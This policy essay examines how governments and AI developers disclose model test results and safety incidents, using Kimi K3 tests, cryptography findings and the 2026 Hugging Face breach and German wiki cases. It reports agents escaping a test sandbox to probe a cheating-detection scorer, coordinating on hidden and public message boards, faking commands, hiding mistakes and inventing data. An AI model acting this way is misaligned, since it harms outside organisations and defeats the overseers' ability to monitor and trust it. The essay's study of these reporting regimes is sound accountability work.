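In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 was the second-best model on this test. By July, Kimi K3, whose developer planned to let anyone download it that month, performed about as well. If the two rounds of testing used comparable settings, an attacker could soon have a model at home that is roughly as capable as one that was close to the best in the world a few months earlier. The figures contain no instructions for an attacker, and a hospital could use them to judge how quickly it needs to improve its defences. However, the test exaggerates the danger because the simulated network has no defenders.

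Criminals can learn from published test results which model to choose. The joint assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. But anyone with a copy of the model could learn this within hours by trying, so publishing the finding gave criminals little help. Without publication, companies deciding whether to use the model would have had to pay for a test or rely on what the developer told them.

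Britain still publishes selectively. The written findings on Kimi K3 give results for the leading American models without naming the models. If AISI tests ten models and publishes results for four, readers don't know whether the other six did better, did worse or belonged to developers that objected. AISI needs developers to keep giving it access to their models, so it may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them, even though, unlike a drug company, it doesn't profit from good results.

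### The reasons for secrecy

Some test results would help attackers directly, such as a working method for breaking into a common program or the laboratory steps a model suggested for making a pathogen more dangerous. Even critics of the American framework accept that the government should withhold such material. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that a secret hacking test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

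A second reason is that publishing a test can make its results unreliable. Suppose a test contains 100 hacking tasks, and a model can solve 40% of tasks it has not seen. If 30 of the tasks leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, its expected score rises from 40 to 58 (30 + 40% of 70), making it look more dangerous than it is. If the test measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a leak could make the model look safer than it is.

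This argument supports keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold for a covered model. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score slightly under it and avoid the early review. Secrecy makes this harder, as it does with OSHA's unannounced threshold for press releases. But developers are the ones with this motive, and the order allows officials to share assessments with them. If developers can learn the threshold, hiding it from journalists and academics does little to prevent this.

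A public test also remains useful for some purposes. The assessment of Kimi K3 relied on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome. The leading American models gained full control of the target on about 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Leaked answers could have inflated Kimi K3's score but would not explain why it was so low.

Of the reasons for withholding results, the hardest to check is that developers might stop cooperating if the results were published. They cannot be sure how a test without safeguards will turn out, and no federal law requires them to take part. NASA solves a similar problem for pilots with anonymous reports, but anonymity would not work with so few developers.

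The evidence suggests that publication has not driven developers away. Three more developers signed agreements in May 2026, although the US government had already published tests of named American models. OpenAI has also lobbied for CAISI to get more money and support. This evidence is limited because the agreements may have promised developers more secrecy than before, and the developers that accepted publication in 2024 may have expected good results.

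A better test would compare developers' participation before and after CAISI stopped reporting in June. If they shared much more afterward, the case for secrecy would be stronger, at least for results that identify developers. Nobody outside the government can make this comparison, because the government has not published the list of participants.

### Which parts the security argument covers

The government could publish its testing rules, announce that it has tested a model, or state its conclusion, while keeping the tests and the dangerous details secret. The national security argument for secrecy applies much more strongly to some of this information than to the rest.

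| Information | Example | Does security require secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Who takes part, and how the government picks trusted partners | Rarely |
| The fact of a test | The model, the tester and the date | Rarely, once the model is on sale |
| The conclusion | How capable the model is, and whether its safeguards work | Sometimes, until somebody fixes a flaw |
| The hazardous detail | Test questions, working attacks and laboratory steps | Usually |

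#### The rules

The White House has weakened its case for hiding the rules by choosing not to classify them. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that the details of some tests should stay secret, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. For example, a government can disclose that it tests whether a model can break into a hospital network without revealing the details of the test.

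Protect Democracy objects that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why. It adds that outside safety researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for dangers they already know about, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if the government had approved its model.

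Londoño's conclusion that a framework like this is worse than none goes too far, because he treats public trust as the purpose of testing, while the order is mainly about cyber defence. If officials find a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, users are safer even if they never hear about it. His objection is stronger when applied to what outsiders can infer from the government's involvement.

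Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw. If the government tests every model but lets all of them go on sale unchanged, 20% of the models on sale are flawed. If it gets developers to fix four out of five flawed models before release, only 4% are flawed. Customers who know only that the government tested a model cannot tell which figure applies. Publishing the rules for what happens after a bad result, along with the number of models that failed, would let them tell without revealing how to exploit a particular model.

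#### The fact of a test

A public list of AI tests would work like a register of drug trials. Readers could see that the government had tested a model and ask for a conclusion if none appeared. The list would also show which models nobody had tested.

The government could add each entry to the list after a fixed period, such as a year. A developer could reasonably object to an entry that revealed an unreleased product, and the delay would protect its launch plans. If the government instead waited until the model was on sale, the entry might never appear for a model that the developer abandoned after a bad test, and the list would omit some of the most informative failures.

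#### The conclusion

The case of Kimi K3 shows that governments can publish a conclusion about hacking without publishing an attack. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves room to withhold dangerous details. He argued that CAISI's earlier work on weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

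In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results as appropriate. The security argument for withholding results hardly applies here, because knowing that a chatbot avoids certain political subjects doesn't help anyone make a weapon, and the chatbot's users are the people who need this information.

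Some conclusions are more dangerous to publish than others. If a test shows that a short phrase disables a popular model's safeguards, even announcing that such a phrase exists would encourage people to look for it. The government would have good reason to tell the developer first and publish after the developer had fixed the problem. A time limit would prevent the delay from becoming permanent. Without one, publication would depend on the agency remembering to do it, an approach that worked poorly in the case of Guidant's defibrillators.

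#### The hazardous detail

The case for secrecy is strong here, but the secret details still need checking. Under the order, the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material, and they do not depend on AI developers for money.

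This would provide a second reader without publishing anything dangerous. The centres are independent of the developers, but they work under contract for some of the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they might be slow to criticise it. Their reviews could still catch technical errors, but would be less convincing if the concern was political favouritism towards a company.

### The cryptography findings

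Conclusions are hardest to separate from hazardous details in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and told the government about them. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. It also says the companies have restricted access to the findings and are building safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

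According to Digg, The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

The public therefore knows that the findings exist and what the companies concluded, but cannot check the conclusion. Publishing more detail could be dangerous. If the companies said which widely used encryption method was weak, skilled attackers would know where to look, and some could use AI to search for the weakness themselves. The name of the encryption method might be enough for them to find it, whereas the score published for Kimi K3 was much less useful to an attacker than the method behind it.

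Defenders need the same information. A bank cannot replace a vulnerable encryption method without knowing which one it is, and large organisations can take years to change all their systems. Meanwhile, a foreign government can record encrypted messages and read them once it learns how. Delaying the public warning by a year may expose another year of messages, even if nobody can exploit the weakness yet.

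The NSA is an awkward choice as the only outside body to decide this trade-off. It helps protect American communications, but it also intercepts foreign ones, and a weakness that others have not noticed could help it do so. Keeping these findings secret for now may be right, but an agency that benefits from the secrecy should not be the only one to judge how long it lasts.

Even here, the government and the companies could publish some of the rules without revealing to attackers which method to examine. They could explain who decides when to warn the makers of affected software, whether cryptographers outside the NSA can check the claim that there is no immediate threat, and when somebody must review the decision to stay silent.

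The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders an unknown amount of time, which helps only if the people who maintain the affected systems learn enough to start repairs before someone else finds the same weakness.

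## AI incidents that regulators and the public learned of late

Governments know when to expect results from their planned tests of AI models, but incidents are unplanned, and the developer is usually in the best position to notice them. In 2026, during training and testing, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and filled a dormant website with thousands of messages. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in five days after the victim announced it. It acknowledged the messages only after outside researchers and reporters exposed them.

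### What developers must report

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to tell the state about any "critical safety incident". All three laws use the same definition, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and has four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
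2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set shorter deadlines than California does:

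| State | In force from | Time to report | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | 2027 |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2028 |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

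All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. Officials may share a report with other parts of government, but the public gets at most an annual summary that combines incidents and omits developers' names. A developer that correctly reports an incident and discloses nothing else therefore creates an informed-regulator case.

The states also have few ways to discover an incident that a developer does not report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first penalty is at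 most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to compel answers.

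### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI's models were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
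|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Some OpenAI staff |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, but not whose models were responsible |
| By 21 July | OpenAI told the European Commission | OpenAI and the Commission |
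| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report that disclosed the May and June warnings | Everyone |

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, says OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for several weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a breach in July and a statement on 21 July.

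OpenAI then told the authorities quickly. A Commission official said on 31 July the company had informed Brussels before the incident became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement.

The August report contained the most damaging evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The August report also showed damage to users of two other services and to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI separately brought in researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to review the breach.

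A duty to report warnings as well as harm might have helped, but only if the report was fast and detailed. If such a duty had covered the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due by 12 July under California's deadline, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. Under New York's, it would have been due by 30 June, leaving about two weeks for somebody to intervene. But OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew far more than a short statement would contain, decided that the evaluation could continue. A state official would have had little reason to overrule them unless the report also included what another OpenAI team had seen in May.

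### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI may not have had to tell any US state about the breach. In the fullest legal analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) set aside three of the four categories because nobody was injured and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if the incident meets all three of its conditions.

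The models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions. They may have deceived their developer, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. It was not clear from the public accounts in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside a test that the developer designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, so KQED goes too far in reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

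The last condition, that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities somewhat increases the damage it could do, and a break-in with limited losses is far from a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the breach.

They also object that these laws make the duty to report depend on facts that a report is supposed to help establish. A developer often cannot tell whether a model meant to deceive it, or whether the risk has grown, until somebody has investigated.

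Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed a stricter one the year before. A narrow definition also has a practical advantage, because officials are more likely to read a few serious reports than thousands of minor ones. Guidant's reports of short circuits were easy to overlook among many minor ones. This argument is weaker for AI at present, since only a few companies train models large enough for the law to cover.

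OpenAI's defenders can also point out that it disclosed the breach without a clear legal duty. But by then Hugging Face had announced that somebody's AI agent had attacked it, and investigators could have traced the agent to OpenAI. The disclosure models predict openness when outsiders know that the evidence exists, as they did here, so an incident unknown to outsiders would be a better test of voluntary disclosure.

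### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade when OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board to help one another with the tasks OpenAI had set them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) provides most of the early dates:

- **24 May:** The agents made their first successful post.
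- **June:** A volunteer or other moderator of the wiki noticed the traffic and began deleting it.
- **21 June:** Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The posts stopped the next day.
- **4 September:** Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 18,000 posts, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEwiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.
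- **5 September:** OpenAI confirmed the incident.
- **7 September:** The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI.

The date on which the posts stopped is uncertain. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents used the site for about two months, which would put the end in late July instead of June. If OpenAI's staff found the wiki on 21 June, they knew more than three weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach that agents were writing to an outside website. If they found it a month later, they were too late to prevent the breach.

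The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, without needing access to OpenAI, and found that many of the agents had used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". They inferred from the timing of the visits that OpenAI's staff had probably seen the posts and shut the agents down. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the incident.

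OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research matter. It called the incident misalignment, meaning a model had acted against human intentions, and said it normally reported misalignment in research publications and system cards. The Hugging Face breach had threatened the security of two companies, so it had gone through a conventional security response. OpenAI added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment.

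This explanation has some merit, since nobody stole anything from the wiki and no one has shown measurable harm. But a system card describes how a model tends to behave. A wiki's moderator could not learn from it who was filling the site with posts, and other websites would not know from it to check for the same activity. OpenAI could have sent the moderator a short notice without settling how the whole industry should report misalignment.

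After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, then by not answering it withheld evidence from legislators that the breach was part of a pattern. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

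#### The filing with an unknown date

The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent its report on the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that whether the company reported "without undue delay" depends on that date. If the Code's 15-day deadline applied, OpenAI should have reported by 6 July if it learned of the wiki on 21 June, or by early August if it learned in late July. A report sent in September would have missed either deadline, but the Commission's statement does not rule out a much earlier filing.

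OpenAI may also have had no deadline. Misalignment without a security breach or measurable harm does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. The reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the models behind the wiki posts were. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

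The Commission could publish the date of the filing without revealing anything about how the models work. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied promptly or reported only when it was about to be exposed, or whether the Commission knew about the wiki for weeks and said nothing.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the EU inquiries

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta reported a similar incident within weeks. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to disclose, either because they search their own records for the same problem or because they expect someone else to find it.

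Anthropic had also told the Commission before it told the public. The AI Office could not yet demand documents when the two companies gave these briefings, so it depended on what they offered. Commission officials said in July that they expected more information and might follow up formally.

By early September, the Commission had asked selected developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This was the first reported use of the new powers. The Commission did not name the developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had not received a request because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

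In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether the models had reached any organisations based in the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing to answer or giving misleading answers, even if it broke no other rule.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

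The AI Act may not cover the breaches, because it exempts research and they happened during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, a reading that legal experts had questioned in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If the exemption applies, Europe's strongest reporting duty begins only when a model goes on sale, and developers could choose not to disclose incidents with their most capable unreleased models.

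### Whether confidential reporting would have caught the incidents

None of these incidents fits a single pattern from start to finish. In May and June, no regulator had the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had not recognised their importance, whereas Cruise knew what it was leaving out of its crash reports. For a short time before 21 July, the Commission knew who was responsible for the breach and the public did not, which made it an informed-regulator case. Anthropic's incidents were also informed-regulator cases before 30 July.

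OpenAI recognised what its agents had done before the Commission knew about the wiki. The Commission learned of it when OpenAI filed its report. If OpenAI filed before 4 September, the Commission then knew about the wiki while the public did not, until the researchers published. American regulators and legislators did not know about it until the press coverage.

A regulator receives a confidential report only if the developer notices the incident, judges it reportable and files the report. Suppose a developer notices 60% of the serious incidents its models cause, considers half of those reportable and reports 90% of that half. The regulator then hears about 27% of serious incidents (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). If heavier fines made the developer report every incident it considered reportable, the share would rise only to 30%. If a broader definition of a reportable incident led it to treat 90% of the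 incidents it noticed as reportable, the share would rise to about 49%. Neither change could raise the share above 60%, the proportion of incidents the developer notices.

OpenAI failed to act on its own warnings in the Hugging Face incident, and the victim caught the attack. In the wiki incident, OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem and stopped it, but then classified it as not needing a report. The visits from OpenAI's network and the employees' accounts suggest that this classification was the larger failure, although The Next Web treats the wiki as a failure of detection because outside researchers found it. A stricter reporting law would therefore have been more likely to reveal the wiki than to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

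Outsiders can sometimes disclose incidents that the developer has not. California's reporting channel is open to the public, so Hugging Face or the wiki's moderator could have used it. But a moderator would first have had to recognise a flood of odd posts as the work of a powerful AI model, and then decide that it met a definition that lawyers find unclear. The researchers succeeded partly because the wiki kept a public history and the agents used OpenAI's name. They would have had much less evidence if the agents had used private servers.

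### OpenAI's disclosure framework

The framework that OpenAI promised after the wiki incident appeared on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It is voluntary and commits the company to telling the public, not just a regulator. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment.
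2. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12.
4. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve other organisations, take longer.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the details. The framework favours disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain. Staff do not first have to prove deception or catastrophic risk, which addresses the weakness Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws.

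OpenAI published accounts of six incidents with the framework. Among other things, its models hid mistakes, invented data and put files on the public internet without permission. The company said it had observed all six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October 2025. Both can be true only if OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident. Either way, the public learned of it nearly a year after it happened.

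The framework might not have changed much in the two earlier cases. The Hugging Face breach was complex and involved another company, so it would probably have gone on the track without a fixed deadline. An employee who wanted to disclose the wiki incident could have flagged it and, if colleagues overruled them, appealed to senior leadership. But if Reuters' account is right, senior leaders already knew about the wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. An appeal to someone outside the company would be more useful then.

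Nobody outside OpenAI enforces the deadlines. Readers could check whether OpenAI met them only if each report gave the date an employee first flagged the case. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that a broader law would cover the next incident whichever company caused it.

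### Proposed changes to incident reporting

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposed definition of such an incident, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

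The definition in OpenAI's proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the wiki incident, because anyone could edit the wiki and the agents took nothing confidential from it. OpenAI made the proposal two weeks before the wiki incident became public, when, according to Reuters, the company's leaders already knew about it. OpenAI may have thought of the wiki as research, but legislators considering the proposal did not know that its definition probably left out a recent incident at the company.

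Some critics see a commercial motive in OpenAI's request for more regulation from California. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that monitoring costs would fall hardest on smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, when it warned that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the cost of compliance. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that the changes might not pass in time.

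Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. The wiki would probably qualify. To keep the burden reasonable, they would accept a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem, and would let developers combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often do not know what to ask until after a serious incident.

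A wider duty to disclose could discourage developers from looking for problems, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing predicts. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about laws that require a company to report its risk assessments without requiring it to conduct any. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company cannot avoid unfavorable findings by skipping them. For incidents, the equivalent would be a duty to monitor models during training and testing, which OpenAI's proposal includes.

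They would keep trade secrets confidential but let governments warn the public and vulnerable companies. The Hugging Face breach supports the case for telling the public. Within days of OpenAI's statement, outside researchers and employees of rival companies were asking how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the models had received and how quickly OpenAI had noticed the breach. If OpenAI had only sent a short confidential report to a state office, the staff there might not have had the expertise to ask those questions, and the people who did would not have known about the breach.

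Every year from January 2027, California must review how SB 53 defines frontier models and the developers that train them. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up any change to that definition separately.

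## Independent evaluators with privileged access

An independent evaluator can read a developer's confidential evidence and publish a judgement that leaves out the hazardous details. Readers then rely on the evaluator instead of the developer, so the evaluator's incentive to tell the truth matters a great deal. The best evidence on such incentives comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

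### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. For most of the factories in the experiment, a private auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported the results to the factory and the state regulator. No auditor could work for the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' certificates. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

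Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
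4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, often just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but standard audits caught only 7%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better firms signing up.

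The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

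Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business despite the checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

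They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, its benefit at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge it, since the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state since 2015.

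The audit reports went to the regulator, so the experiment shows that independent evaluators can correct the information a regulator holds. It does not test what happens when the public sees their findings. Maharashtra, a neighbouring state, has published star ratings of factories based on government pollution tests. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that a public rating made the regulator more likely to send a factory a notice with legal force.

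### The review of the Hugging Face incident

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data, and they spent six days there in total.

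They received about 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board that the AI agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

OpenAI set the dates of the review as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

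Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the published analysis is 91 pages long. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it read their transcripts and disqualified them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not run this check. They also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, which corrected the usual account that the agents were looking for them. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

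The review covers much less of OpenAI's conduct. Its terms excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. The evaluators therefore could not judge the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the May warnings came before their start date. Their remit also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Nine days after they published, other researchers exposed the messages on the German wiki. Wijk and colleagues had already mentioned that, according to OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

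OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, covers more of the company's conduct. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report in advance or check its claims. Forlini notes that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

The volume of evidence also limited the review. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the evaluators had to rely on AI for much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained commands or results that the agents had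 faked, though the fakes the evaluators found were small and obvious. Future evaluators will probably face the same problem, and using models from more than one developer would at least reduce their dependence on the company under review.

### What an evaluator can publish

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators to work inside developers' offices with access similar to an employee's. They compare four ways to report the findings to the public:

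| What the public gets | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers may be more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix problems |
| The purpose and dates of the review | Outsiders know that someone looked | Readers may mistake a review for a clean result |
| A summary of the findings, limits and recommendations | Some accountability, with less material to redact | Readers cannot check the evidence |
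| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can check the reasoning | More work, and a greater risk of exposing secrets |

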